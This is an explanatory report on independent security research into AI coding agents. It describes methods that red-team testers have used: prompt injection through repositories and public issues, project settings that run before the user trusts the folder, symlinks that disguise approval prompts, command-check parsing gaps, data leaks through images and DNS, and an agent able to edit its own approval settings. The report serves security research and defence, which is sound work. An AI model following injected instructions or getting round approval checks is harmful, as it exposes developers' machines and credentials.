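# Independent vulnerability research on AI coding tools as evidence about AI security

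## Agentic developer tools and the people who test them

An agentic developer tool, or coding agent, is a program in which a language model reads and edits code, runs commands and calls other services to complete a developer's task. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor, and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. Older coding assistants only produced text, which the developer had to copy into a file. A coding agent changes the files itself, usually on the developer's machine and with much of the developer's access to data, passwords and networks.

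An attacker who gains control of an AI coding agent also gains whatever access the agent has. Researchers outside the companies that make these tools therefore look for flaws in them, report the flaws, and publish their findings. This independent vulnerability research supplies much of the public evidence about how secure the tools are. The value of that evidence depends on what the researcher tested, which settings they used, how often the attack worked, and what the vendor had promised to prevent.

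### One request, step by step

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes six steps the tool takes when a developer types "fix the failing tests": it runs the tests, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits them, and runs the tests again. The sequence isn't scripted in advance, so the next step changes if the error output points somewhere unexpected.

The language model can only produce text. At each step it proposes an action, such as running a command, in a format that ordinary software can read. That software, called the harness, checks whether the action needs permission, carries it out, and adds the result to the text that goes back to the model. The model then proposes another action, and the cycle ends when it proposes none. Anthropic writes in its glossary that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

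Codex, Cursor and Copilot's agent follow the same cycle, and a flaw in any of them can lie in the model, in the harness or in how the two interact. The model may propose an action the developer didn't want, or the harness may run an action without the required permission. A vendor can usually fix a mistake in the harness with a software update. A model's tendency to follow bad instructions is harder to remove because no single line of code causes it.

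### Where outside text enters

The model works from a single stretch of text called the context window. According to Anthropic, it holds the conversation, file contents, command output, the project's instruction file and the vendor's system instructions. The developer typed very little of this. In the failing-tests example, strangers may have written some of the source files, since most projects build on public code, and the error output may include messages from a third-party library. A web search brings in pages that anyone could have published, and a connected service such as an issue tracker brings in whatever its users post. Even the instruction file, which tells the agent about the project's conventions, can arrive with a repository (a shared project folder) that the developer copied from the internet.

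The harness can label each piece of text with its origin, and vendors train their models to put the user's wishes first. But nothing inside the model enforces the distinction between data and instructions the way an operating system enforces file permissions.

The harness reads some outside material directly, such as settings files in a repository, without it passing through the model. *AI Coding Tools Carry Hidden Risks as Claude Flaws Exposed Developer Machines* (2026) describes flaws that researchers at the security company Check Point found in Claude Code, which allowed malicious settings in a shared repository to run commands or steal the keys to a developer's account. Vendors have since limited what such files can do. According to Anthropic's documentation, a project's settings files in current versions of Claude Code cannot switch on automatic approval or turn off permission checks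 for a session.

### Where the safeguards sit

As a first safeguard, Claude Code asks developers whether they trust a folder when they first start it there, before any work begins. Codex may also stay in a read-only state until the user has trusted the folder, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Security researchers use the term "workspace trust" for the user's statement, usually made with one click, that the files in a folder are safe to work with. People often make this statement before reading any of the files.

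The harness may then show an approval prompt before it acts on the model's proposal. The permission mode determines which actions need a person's approval, which go to an automatic check and which run without either. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Cursor's *Agent Security* describes a default under which the agent reads files and searches code freely but needs approval for sensitive actions. A prompt protects only people who read it, and an agent can produce hundreds. Ari Marzouk, a researcher who has studied many of these products, argued on the podcast Resilient Cyber that the resulting fatigue pushes developers to switch the prompts off.

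Vendors have responded by handing much of the reviewing to a second model, a classifier that examines each action and blocks those it rates as risky. Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for new sessions on several subscription plans from 14 August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*), and later versions extended that default to terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Codex has a comparable reviewer, but in the version OpenAI documents, approval requests go to the user unless someone changes the setting. None of these companies presents the classifier as a guarantee. Anthropic warns that auto mode "reduces permission prompts but does not guarantee safety", and Cursor states that its own version is not a security boundary. Finding a single wrong verdict therefore confirms something the vendors already concede, and measuring how often a classifier errs is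 more informative.

The last safeguard is the sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a running command. By default, Codex on a developer's machine gives commands no network access and lets them write only inside the project's workspace. These limits apply even when an attacker has deceived both the model and the user, so a sandbox is stronger protection than a warning. The sandbox also changes what other safeguards cover. For example, Codex's automatic reviewer examines only actions that already need approval, such as a request to leave the sandbox, and actions within the limits run without further review. A tester who reports that no prompt appeared therefore needs to say whether the sandbox was on.

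### The vocabulary of a security finding

In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or a code file, so that the model acts against its user. It is indirect because the attacker never types anything into the tool. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, describes one example. AI security researchers at Mozilla's 0DIN showed that instructions in an apparently clean repository could lead Claude Code to run commands that gave an outsider access to the machine. The entry describes a proof of concept, a harmless demonstration that an attack works, and names no victim, although the explanation of its label refers to "direct harm to developers".

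A threat model states what the attacker controls, what the user does and what the product promises to prevent. Two people with different threat models can agree on every observed fact and still disagree about whether there is a vulnerability. When the security company Wiz reported a flaw to Anthropic in February 2026, Anthropic answered that the scenario fell outside its threat model because the user had confirmed that they trusted the folder and had then approved the action.

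A CVE is a public identifier for one vulnerability in one product. It lets vendors, researchers and customers know they mean the same flaw. Vendors often assign CVEs to flaws in their own products, as Amazon Web Services did for one of the flaws in Wiz's *GhostApproval*, so a product's CVE count partly reflects how readily its maker issues them.

Many CVEs come with a CVSS severity score from 0 to 10. The score reflects what an attack requires, such as whether the attacker can work over a network or needs access to the machine and whether a user must click something, and how much harm the attack could do if it succeeds. One of the CVEs for Check Point's findings has a score of 8.7, which the standard labels "high". The score doesn't estimate how many people attackers will actually hit or, for a coding agent, how often the model acts on the attacker's input.

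Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. In a typical case, Wiz reported its finding to Cursor on 27 February 2026, Cursor released a fix and a CVE on 5 June, and Wiz published on 8 July. This gives users a chance to update before attackers learn the details. It also means that a finding about these fast-changing tools can describe a version several months old by the time it is published.

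The attack success rate is the share of attempts in a defined test that achieve the attacker's goal. If an attack works in 12 of 80 attempts, the rate is 15 percent. Exploits for conventional software flaws often work every time or not at all, but a language model can respond differently to the same input on different runs, so one success gives almost no information about the rate. The same product can also have a very different rate with another model, in another permission mode or against an attacker who keeps revising the attack, so a measured rate applies only to the conditions tested.

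### Who does the testing

Some of the best-known work comes from individuals. Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace the Red, announced a series of more than twenty posts for August 2025 on flaws in Claude Code, Codex, Copilot, Cursor and other agents. According to CCC's *Speaker Profile* for the 2025 congress of Germany's Chaos Computer Club, his day job was directing the red team at the games company Electronic Arts. A red team attacks its own company's systems to find weak points. In Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), he writes that he did the work over many evenings and weekends. He wanted to make developers aware of the risks and help them see through marketing claims about systems that nobody can yet build securely.

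Researchers like Rehberger can also gain conference invitations, a reputation and sometimes a bug bounty, which is a vendor's payment for a valid report. Since his salary comes from elsewhere, he has little need of any one vendor's goodwill, and he has used that freedom to complain publicly that some vendors ignored his reports for months. However, someone working only at weekends has limited time, enough to show convincingly that an attack is possible but rarely enough to repeat it hundreds of times across versions and settings. Rehberger reports that every coding agent he reviewed had vulnerabilities, which is strong evidence that flaws were common in 2025 but offers little help in ranking the products.

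Security companies have staff for larger projects, but they also have products to sell. Wiz tested six products in one study. Near the end of its write-up, it explains how its own product, Wiz Sensor, detects the attack, and the page closes with an offer of a demonstration. Check Point also sells security products, and publishing research brings such companies attention from potential customers. This commercial motive doesn't make the findings false, and Anthropic patched all three of the flaws that Check Point's Aviv Donenfeld and Oded Vanunu reported between July and October 2025. The motive is more likely to affect how companies present their findings, because a memorable name and a claim about a whole industry attract more attention than a modest description of one bug.

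Conferences also favor successful attacks. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) covers a talk at that security conference in which researchers demonstrated attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that were running in the vendors' own GitHub repositories. A successful attack on three well-known vendors' agents makes a better talk than a careful negative result on one of them, and audiences hear much less about attacks that failed.

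Academic groups work for publications, citations and grants. Reviewers tend to ask for repeatable methods and comparisons across models, which favours standard sets of test cases and measured success rates. But research teams often build a simplified agent so that they can control every condition, and their results may then be much better evidence about the model than about the harness that customers use. Peer review is also slow, and products change while a paper waits.

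Non-profits may test a product to influence policy. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and argues for limits on its use, published a report by Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov on 8 July 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, they obtained remote code execution, the ability to run commands on someone else's machine, through Claude Code (with three Claude models) and Codex (with GPT-5.5). They were testing the agents on a task that vendors advertise, checking untrusted code for security problems.

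The AI Now Institute concludes from this result that agentic AI is unfit for safety-critical and national security work, and that better models cannot fix the problem. The demonstration is good evidence about the tested combinations of product and model. The wider conclusion also assumes that the design of language models prevents them from separating data from instructions well enough for such work. This assumption may be right, but two successful attacks are not enough to establish it.

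### Independent of whom, and how far

"Independent" here means independent of the vendor whose product the researcher tests, and independence is a matter of degree. A researcher may work for the vendor, take its bounty payments, compete with it or have no connection to it. An outside firm that the vendor chose and paid to carry out a commissioned evaluation is less independent than Rehberger, even if its staff are just as skilled and honest. Readers can gauge independence by asking who paid for the work, who picked the products and settings, and who could have stopped publication.

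If other people can repeat an attack, it hardly matters who discovered it. A researcher's interests have more influence on which targets they choose, how they rate severity, and which failures go unreported.

Marzouk's case shows how easy the connections are to miss. In December 2025 The Hacker News (2025) reported his study of AI programming tools, which found more than thirty vulnerabilities in products including GitHub Copilot and its rivals Cursor and Windsurf. The notes to Resilient Cyber's *Exploiting AI IDEs*, an interview with him about the study, list his employers and end with "currently Microsoft". Microsoft owns GitHub, so by the time of the interview he worked for the maker of one of the products he had tested. It is unclear from the notes whether he already worked there during the six months of research, and nothing in them suggests that Microsoft had any part in it. The published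 results don't look like favouritism either, since Marzouk told The Hacker News that his attacks affected every tool he tested. Still, readers who use the study to compare Copilot with Cursor should know about his job at Microsoft.

Wiz had a closer and better-documented tie to a vendor. Google agreed in March 2025 to buy the company, and Google (2026) announced the completion of the purchase on 11 March 2026. Thirteen days before that announcement, Wiz had reported a flaw in Antigravity, Google's coding agent. When Wiz published in July, it belonged to one of the six vendors it was judging, a competitor of the other five. Wiz does not mention this in its write-up. It rates Google's flaw as critical, which suggests little leniency, but it also praises Google's response as constructive and cites the decisions by Google, Amazon and Cursor to fix the flaw as a point against Anthropic's refusal.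 A reader can discount that praise and still rely on what Wiz found in Cursor, because Cursor accepted the report and shipped a fix.

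## Choosing the version, the default settings and the attacker to test

The choices a tester makes before the first attack can determine the result. The tester picks a product version, a model, a permission mode and a machine, and also assumes what the attacker controls and which buttons the user clicks.

The default configuration is the set of settings a user gets without changing anything, for a given version and subscription plan. Tests of the defaults matter especially because the vendor chose those settings and can't blame a careless customer for weakening the product. The defaults also apply to people who never made a decision about security and may not know there was one to make. An attack that works under the defaults presumably threatens everyone who kept them. If an attack needs an unusual option, it threatens a smaller group, usually of unknown size, and whoever turned the option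 on shares the responsibility.

This is a good reason to test the defaults first, but a flaw in the default configuration may require an unlikely attacker, and a flaw that appears only under another setting may affect many people if many users choose that setting. The argument also depends on a product having one default, but Claude Code has had several at once.

### The test record

A test record briefly states the conditions of a test so that someone else can repeat it or judge how far its result extends. It gives the product version, which identifies the harness, and lists the model separately because one harness can run many models. It also gives the permission mode and the subscription plan, since vendors have set different defaults for different plans. It includes the operating system because a sandbox that holds on one system may fail on another. According to OpenAI, Codex enforces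 its sandbox through different mechanisms on macOS, Linux and Windows. Finally, the record states what the attacker controls and what the user clicks or types.

The AI Now Institute's July 2026 test gives enough detail to fill in most of such a record. The record below covers the Claude Code half of the test.

| Entry | Conditions |
| :--- | :--- |
| Product version | Claude Code command line, 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198 and 2.1.199 |
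| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, or Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort |
| Permission mode | Auto mode |
| Plan | Not stated |
| Operating system | Linux, installed directly or in a container |
| Additions | No plugins, outside tool servers or custom configuration files |
| What the attacker controls | The files of a third-party library that the user has copied to the machine |
| What the user does | Asks for a security test of the library and approves nothing after that |
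| Outcome | The attacker's program ran on the machine |

The description of the set-up lists four versions and three models without pairing them, so a reader can't tell whether the testers tried all twelve combinations. It also omits the testers' subscription plan. This matters little here, because every plan started in Manual mode in those versions and the testers had to select auto mode. For a test run two months later, the same omission would leave the starting mode unclear.

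The institute calls this an "out-of-the-box configuration". The testers added nothing to the product, but they didn't use its default permission mode. Anthropic gives version 2.1.228 as the earliest that could start in auto mode by default. The Codex test, on version 0.142.4 with GPT-5.5, used automatic review, which users also had to switch on. In July, the result therefore applied to people who had chosen automatic review. Claude Code now defaults to the mode the institute tested, so the finding is relevant to many more people. The finding doesn't show that the attack still works, because Anthropic has also changed the reviewing model and the harness.

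### How much to give the attacker

A finding is stronger when the attacker needs less access, such as only the ability to publish a web page or post in a public issue tracker, which almost anyone can do. A test that assumes the attacker can already run programs on the developer's machine proves little, because such an attacker gains little from hijacking the agent.

The AI Now Institute's attacker falls in between, since they must get altered files into a library that the victim will examine. The institute cites two kinds of precedent to defend this assumption. The maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool for Java, had added instructions telling AI agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. Claude Code detected that attempt and stopped, though other agents did not. Outsiders have also compromised legitimate projects, including a widely used package for the machine-learning framework PyTorch, and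 spread malicious files to everyone who installed the update. These cases show that the assumed access is realistic, but not how often a developer would ask an agent to review such a library.

An easy attack can still depend on an unusual set-up. Maher (2026), in *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust*, a digest from the monitoring company Datadog, summarises a finding by Pillar Security about Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. A malicious public GitHub issue could reach an automated workflow that ran the agent with high privileges, expose a cloud credential and lead to access to the cloud project behind it. Nearly anyone can post an issue, but someone had set up that workflow with those privileges. The result therefore applies to automated workflows of that kind and provides little evidence about the risk to a developer who runs Gemini CLI directly.

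Researchers should also record whether the attacker could practise on the product. An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack after seeing how the product responds, is a harder test than a fixed list of attacks. Real attackers can usually install the same product and practise on it.

### Defaults that move

When Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, Claude Code asked by default before every file write and shell command, a setting Anthropic called "purposefully conservative" (Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026)). Seven months later, most new sessions started without these prompts. The dates below come from that launch post, Anthropic's weekly product notes, its August announcement and the Claude Code changelog.

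| Date in 2026 | What changed |
| :--- | :--- |
| 24 March | Auto mode becomes available as a preview on the Team plan |
| 18–22 May | Pro subscribers can select it |
| 10 July | It becomes generally available to all users |
| 14 August | New sessions on Pro, Max and Team start in it; it stays opt-in for Enterprise, the Claude API and cloud providers such as Amazon Bedrock |
| 25 September | Interactive sessions on outside cloud providers, or with telemetry (usage reporting) off, start in it |
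| 28 September | Terminal and VS Code sessions start in it on every plan and provider |
| 29 September | Some scripted runs start in it too |
| 16 October | Those scripted runs go back to Manual mode |
| 22 October | Anthropic announces it as the coming default in most other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team |

A report that gives only "default settings, September 2026" could therefore describe either mode. Even the exact date and plan may not be enough to tell which. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, as it stood on 23 September, listed several exceptions for people on plans where auto mode was already the default. A first session after installation could start in Manual mode if Claude Code hadn't yet fetched its feature flags, which are switches the company sets remotely. Any session with flag fetching turned off also started in Manual mode. Careful testers often reinstall the product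 for each run on a locked-down machine, so they were more likely than ordinary customers to hit these exceptions. They could have measured Manual mode while believing they had measured what subscribers get. Testers should record the mode shown in the status bar instead of inferring it from the documentation.

In current versions, terminal and VS Code sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations with Anthropic's HIPAA configuration (for US health data), unless something else sets the mode. A session also falls back to Manual if its model doesn't support auto mode or if Anthropic has temporarily turned auto mode off on its servers.

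On 3 July 2026, Anthropic renamed the mode that asks before most actions from "default" to Manual in the product, but settings files still use the value `default`. Since August, that mode has no longbeen the default configuration for most subscribers, so "we tested in default mode" could mean either the mode that asks before most actions or the configuration most subscribers now get by default. Readers can usually tell which one the tester meant from the version number and a note of whether the agent asked for approval.

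### The same word in other products

According to documentation OpenAI published by June 2026, the permissions Codex recommends depend on whether a folder is under version control, such as Git. If it is, Codex recommends letting the agent edit files and run commands inside the workspace, with approval needed to go further. Otherwise, it recommends read-only access. A tester who copies hostile files into a plain folder may therefore be testing a more restricted agent than a developer with a normal repository would use.

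By default, Codex searches the web through an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching pages live. If the user gives the agent full access, the default switches to live results. An attacker who has just published a malicious page may be unable to reach a default Codex session through search, though OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

In September, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions page (*权限*) still recommended workspace access with user approval for most tasks. In the desktop app, automatic review and full access don't appear in the permissions menu until someone enables them in the settings.

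Claude Code's default relies on a second model, and the user turns on the command sandbox separately. Codex starts with its sandbox on and, like Cursor, asks a person to approve riskier actions. A comparison under default settings shows what customers would get from each product, but not which underlying model better resists malicious instructions. To compare the models, a tester would have to remove or equalise the other safeguards, and the result would describe a configuration that few customers use. Both comparisons are legitimate as long as nobody presents one as the other.

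Codex's settings change too. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026), a personal blog post from the end of August, reported that OpenAI had retired the `untrusted` approval policy, under which Codex asked before running anything except commands known to be safe. Users who relied on it to check edits inside the sandbox would have to write their own rules. If that account is right, researchers using a current version can't exactly repeat older tests that used this policy.

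### What users do with the settings

Many people change the defaults, and many who keep them don't use them as the designers hoped. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts probably concern harmless commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem to examine plans more closely than repeated requests to run commands.

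Users show the same impatience in their settings files. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and "another 43%" allow interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. Almost half of active users had in effect removed the prompt for shell commands in the first case, and about a quarter in the second.

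Anthropic also reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypassPermissions mode, which skips nearly all prompts and safety checks. Because this is a share of sessions rather than users, a few heavy users could account for much of it. Another figure, 62%, is easy to overinterpret because it combines people who have used that mode with people who have clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, a far smaller concession.

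The company published these numbers to argue for making auto mode the default, a case it also supports with its own safety tests. It doesn't explain how it counted, and outsiders can't verify the numbers. The shares have probably shifted since August, but they are still the best available evidence about how people configure the product. They also weaken the usual objection to tests outside the default settings, because if a quarter of sessions run without checks, a test without checks covers a setup that people actually use.

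A tester who adds allow rules to imitate these users must also record the mode, because the same rules behave differently in each. In Manual mode, a rule that allows Python lets Python commands run without a prompt. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends broad rules like this one so that the classifier still checks the commands, and it restores the rules when the user leaves the mode.

### Set-ups that mislead

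Switched-off safeguards are the easiest problem to find, because a reader can search the description of the test for conspicuous setting names such as `bypassPermissions`, `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, "full access" or `--yolo`. A result obtained with safeguards off is evidence about the model's own resistance and about users who work with those settings. If the report doesn't name the mode and states only that the agent never asked for permission, the reader can't tell whether a safeguard failed or was never on.

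The opposite mistake makes a product look safer than it is. Testers like to run agents from scripts because scripts make hundreds of attempts practical. According to Anthropic, a scripted run in Claude Code 2.1.302 and later starts in Manual mode if no permission mode is set, and it refuses any action that needs approval unless the tester has arranged another way to approve it. Many attacks would fail in such a run only because nobody was there to approve the action. Long sessions distort results too. Auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in total. If a tester makes fifty attempts in one session, Claude Code may have left auto mode well before the end. A trustworthy report states whether each attempt began in a new session and whether the harmless part of the task succeeded.

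Readers can spot an outdated version by comparing the tested version with the vendor's release notes. The Claude Code changelog lists five dated releases between 3 and 10 November 2026, so almost every published test covers an old version. This matters only if a later release changed the tested safeguard. Vendors' own evidence becomes outdated just as quickly. Anthropic published a commissioned comparison with Codex on 7 August using versions from mid-July, and noted in a footnote that OpenAI had since released a new version of its automatic reviewer.

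Changes on the vendor's servers are harder to detect because the version number on the tester's machine stays the same. Anthropic has been moving the review of actions from Claude Code's own classifier requests to its servers, in stages that depend on the version, plan and session type. Two testers with identical software could therefore face different reviewers on the same day. The tested model can also change. According to the changelog, the 9 November release switched users who had saved Fable 5.1 as their model to the current Fable model, immediately on some plans. Claude Code can also switch models automatically after a safety system flags a message, which is a particular risk in a test full of hostile text.

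Readers should be wary of reports that give only a model family and a testing period of several weeks. In better reports, the researchers log the exact model for each attempt and repeat a few early attempts at the end. If the repeats give very different results, something may have changed in between, although some variation is normal for a language model. Claude Code's status command shows whether the server is reviewing actions, and its debug log can show which model the classifier used.

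The last problem is that the tester assumes the user will trust a hostile folder. According to Maher's summary, Datadog's researchers found that project settings in both Codex and Claude Code could run code after the user had trusted the project but before the first prompt, model response or command approval. The permission mode hardly matters for a flaw like this, because the code runs before there is any proposed action to review. The whole attack depends on the user's one click to trust the project, and vendors and researchers disagree about who is responsible for that click.

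A phrase such as "once the project is opened" can obscure the fact that the user had to click to accept a trust prompt. Readers need a statement that the prompt appeared and the tester accepted it, since a test machine may have stored an earlier acceptance. It also helps to know the prompt's wording and which credentials were on the machine. Datadog advises people to open unfamiliar projects in disposable environments without sensitive credentials. An attacker would find little to steal there, so a demonstration on a laptop full of working passwords applies only to developers who don't follow that advice.

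## What kinds of flaw the testing has found

Most published attacks on coding agents work only if the model follows an instruction from someone other than its user and the harness then carries out an action it should have stopped. The model's failure is much the same in each attack, so it is more useful to classify the flaws by how the harness fails. In each kind below, the tool's makers relied on an assumption that researchers showed to be false.

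| Kind of flaw | Assumption that failed | Where the fault mainly lies |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Project settings that act too early | Nothing in a project takes effect until the user agrees | Harness |
| Misleading or missing approval prompts | Users can see what they are approving | Harness |
| Faulty command checks | The check and the shell interpret a command in the same way | Harness |
| Old editor features | Only the user writes the files that control the editor | Design |
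| Overlooked outbound channels | Data leaves only through tools meant for the network | Harness and design, with a deceived model |
| Agents in build pipelines | Text from strangers is only something to read | Design, with a deceived model |

A harness fault here means the software doesn't do what its makers intended. With a design fault, every part works as intended but the combination is unsafe. To fix a design fault, the vendor has to make the feature less convenient or put another safeguard around it.

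### Project settings that act before the user agrees

Claude Code lets a team keep shared settings in the project folder, so everyone who copies the project gets the same set-up. Anyone who can add files to the project can also change those settings. The three flaws that Check Point found came from this arrangement (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026, *Caught in the Hook*).

Hooks are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. The researchers added a hook that opened the Calculator app, then started Claude Code in the folder. Calculator opened as soon as they accepted the trust dialog. They had expected another permission prompt first, because the dialog mentioned running files "with your permission" and Claude Code normally required approval for each shell command. Anthropic responded in August 2025 by making the dialog's warning clearer and publishing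 a security advisory.

CVE-2025-59536 concerns tool servers, programs that give an agent extra abilities through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Claude Code starts each server by running a command from a project file. The improved dialog warned about this, but another project setting could approve the servers in advance, and the command then ran before the user answered. Anthropic's fix of 22 September 2025 prevents the servers from starting until the user approves, whatever the project's settings.

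CVE-2026-21852 exposed the developer's API key, the secret that identifies a paying account. A project setting could change the address Claude Code sent its requests to, and the tool sent several requests containing the key before the user had answered the trust dialog. Starting Claude Code in a hostile folder was therefore enough to expose the key. Anthropic fixed the flaw on 28 December 2025 by blocking all requests until the user agrees. HackerNoon (2026) lists versions before 2.0.65 as vulnerable.

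ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* (2026) gives CVE-2025-59536 a severity score of 8.7 and CVE-2026-21852 a score of 5.3. Donenfeld and Vanunu point out that a stolen key may give access to a whole team's shared files, while running commands compromises one developer's machine. But an attacker who can run commands on that machine can probably also read the key there, and so may reach the shared files too.

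The tool-server and key flaws are clear errors because Claude Code acted before the user had said whether they trusted the folder, so no vendor could blame the user's trust. With hooks, the user had clicked to trust the folder, and the dispute is about what a reasonable person would have thought the click permitted. Datadog later found that project settings in Codex and Claude Code could run code between the trust click and the first prompt, which raises the same question.

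OpenAI's Codex command-line tool had a comparable flaw. According to The Hacker News, it ran commands from a project's tool-server settings at start-up without asking the user (CVE-2025-61260). None of these flaws depends on deceiving the model, so a model that ignored every malicious instruction would not have prevented them.

### Approval prompts that hide the action

An approval prompt protects a careful user only if it describes what the harness will do. A symbolic link, a file that points to another file, can make that description wrong, because the harness checks a name inside the project but reads or writes a file somewhere else. Wiz's GhostApproval exploits such links (Mascellino, *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, July 2026).

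*Takedown*, a 2025 paper by Lee, Kim and colleagues at the Korean university KAIST, had already documented the mistake. It reports that seven of the eight coding agents examined mishandled links pointing outside the project. The true number may be six, because the paper's results show that one of the agents had no file tools of its own. Either way, the mistake was common enough that anyone testing a coding agent should look for it.

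Some actions run without a prompt because the harness lets third parties decide whether one is needed. One of the eight agents let each third-party editor extension set whether its tools required approval. Of the ten most-installed extensions that offered such tools, seven didn't require it. These included a web-search tool from Microsoft, although the agent's own web tool always required approval. An attacker who had misled the model could use the extension to bypass an approval step that the agent's makers considered necessary.

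Vendors can fix the link problem by having the tool work out a file's real location before it prompts the user. Wording the prompt clearly is harder. The dialog in the hooks case mentioned running files, but two security researchers who were looking for flaws still expected another prompt before anything ran.

### Checks that interpret a command differently from the shell

The shell is the program that carries out typed commands. Many agents let a few harmless commands run without approval, so the harness has to work out from a line of text which commands the shell will run. This is difficult because one line can contain several commands, or one command inside another. If the harness detects only one harmless command but the shell runs two, nobody has approved the extra one.

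Lee and colleagues tested how the eight agents handled nine groups of special characters from the manual of Bash, a common shell. Four agents recognised some groups and missed others. Two of these missed only line breaks, which was enough to let a second command through. Another two agents asked the user whenever a special character appeared. The remaining two did not check for special characters. One left the decision to its model by default, and the other ran commands without asking.

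Asking the user about every special character causes more interruptions, but the vendor no longer has to reproduce the shell's grammar exactly. A separate weakness was that one agent accepted any line containing the name of a command on its permitted list, even if the shell would run something else.

Six of the fifteen issues that the KAIST team reported concerned command checks or lists of permitted commands, and both issues that received CVEs were errors in reading commands. Vendors probably find these reports hard to reject, because reading commands correctly is the check's only task. The comparison is rough, though, because the researchers left out reports that vendors had dismissed as intended behaviour.

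Sometimes a check is missing because each of two programs relies on the other to make it. Two agents in the study could run tools that the user had disabled. The researchers also found that Anthropic's API passed on requests for tools the agent had never offered to the model, while the APIs for OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models rejected them. No standard specified whether the agent or the API was responsible for this check. An agent that relied on the API for it could therefore lose the check when its user switched models, even if the agent's own code stayed the same.

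### Old editor features in an agent's hands

Code editors have long read settings files that name programs to run or web addresses to load. Developers accepted this because they wrote the files themselves or got them from colleagues. Coding agents can write the same files, so an attacker who misleads the model can reach features that the editor's makers never meant to expose.

IDEsaster, Marzouk's 2025 study of AI programming tools, consists largely of such cases. The Hacker News describes three groups of attacks. In one, the agent writes a file that refers to an outside address, and the editor leaks data when it tries to load it. In the other two, the agent changes settings so that the editor runs a program the attacker chose. Marzouk told the outlet that makers of AI tools treat the editor's features as "inherently safe because they've been there for years".

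The attacks through editor settings require the agent to write files without asking, which The Hacker News says is the default for files inside the project. Vendors have a reason for this default, since an agent that asked before every edit would be tiresome to use. They can require approval for only the dangerous files, but an editor may have hundreds of settings, and extensions add more, so a vendor that protects the files named in one report may leave other dangerous files unprotected.

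Lee and colleagues found a variant in which an agent kept the setting that controls its own approval prompts in a project file it could edit without approval. The vendor had in effect allowed the agent to change the rules that restricted it. Vendors can fix this by keeping such settings where the agent can't write, but they first have to notice which of many ordinary files have become security controls.

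### Data that leaves by overlooked routes

A harness that asks for approval before the agent opens a web page may still let data out in other ways. For example, displaying an image from the internet sends a request to the server that holds it, and the requested address can contain stolen text. Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up*, Rehberger's list of his August 2025 posts, includes leaks through diagrams in Cursor and through images in Amp Code. In Claude Code (CVE-2025-55284) and Amazon Q Developer, the data left through DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. A DNS lookup looks routine, but it passes the requested name to outside servers.

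Twelve of the 29 titles on Rehberger's list mention data or secrets leaking, while five mention running commands or code. These counts reflect where he found publishable flaws, not how often attackers exploit either kind. Leaks deserve attention because they can happen even in a tool that requires approval before running each command.

Vendors can close each of these channels separately, usually by changing the harness. The design problem is that so many ordinary features contact the internet. A sandbox that cuts off network access for the agent's commands helps, but it doesn't stop the editor itself from loading a picture.

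Leaks also show why testers should try flaws in combination. Three agents in the KAIST study could read files outside the project without approval, which by itself only brings a private file into the model's context. But one of the three could also display diagrams that loaded outside images, and another could fetch web pages without asking. Either ability gave an attacker a way to send the file's contents elsewhere. A tester who examined file access and image display separately might have rated both as minor.

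### Agents that read strangers' text in build pipelines

A build pipeline is an automated service that tests and packages software. It often runs whenever someone proposes a change or reports a problem. Developers have added coding agents to these pipelines to sort reports, label proposed changes and draft replies. These tasks require the agent to read text written by strangers, and no user is present to approve its actions.

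The Hacker News reports that PromptPwnd, a class of attacks the security company Aikido described, uses such text to make the agent run privileged tools already built into the pipeline. Pillar Security's attack on a Gemini CLI workflow and the attacks on three vendors' own repositories described in the Black Hat talk belong to the same class. Red Hat (2026) notes that pipeline runs often have permission to change the project's code and access to deployment keys or passwords for cloud services.

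The risk to a repository that uses AI for such tasks depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An attacker can do far more damage through an agent that can publish a release than through one that can only add labels. Aikido's Rein Daelman says that any such repository is at risk of several kinds of compromise, which is too broad if it means that all of them are equally exposed. The flaw is letting an agent with powerful credentials act on public text unattended. A project can reduce the danger without waiting for a better model by removing credentials that the task doesn't need.

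### The surveys behind these findings

Three surveys from 2025 supply much of the evidence. They overlap, and their authors counted different things.

| Survey | Products | Result | CVEs |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Month of AI Bugs (August 2025) | 15 named in post titles | 29 posts; over two dozen new vulnerabilities | Two in post titles |
| IDEsaster (December 2025) | At least nine | Over 30 vulnerabilities; every tested product affected | 24 |
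| Takedown (2025) | Eight, without names | 15 reported issues; attackers' commands ran in five agents | Two |

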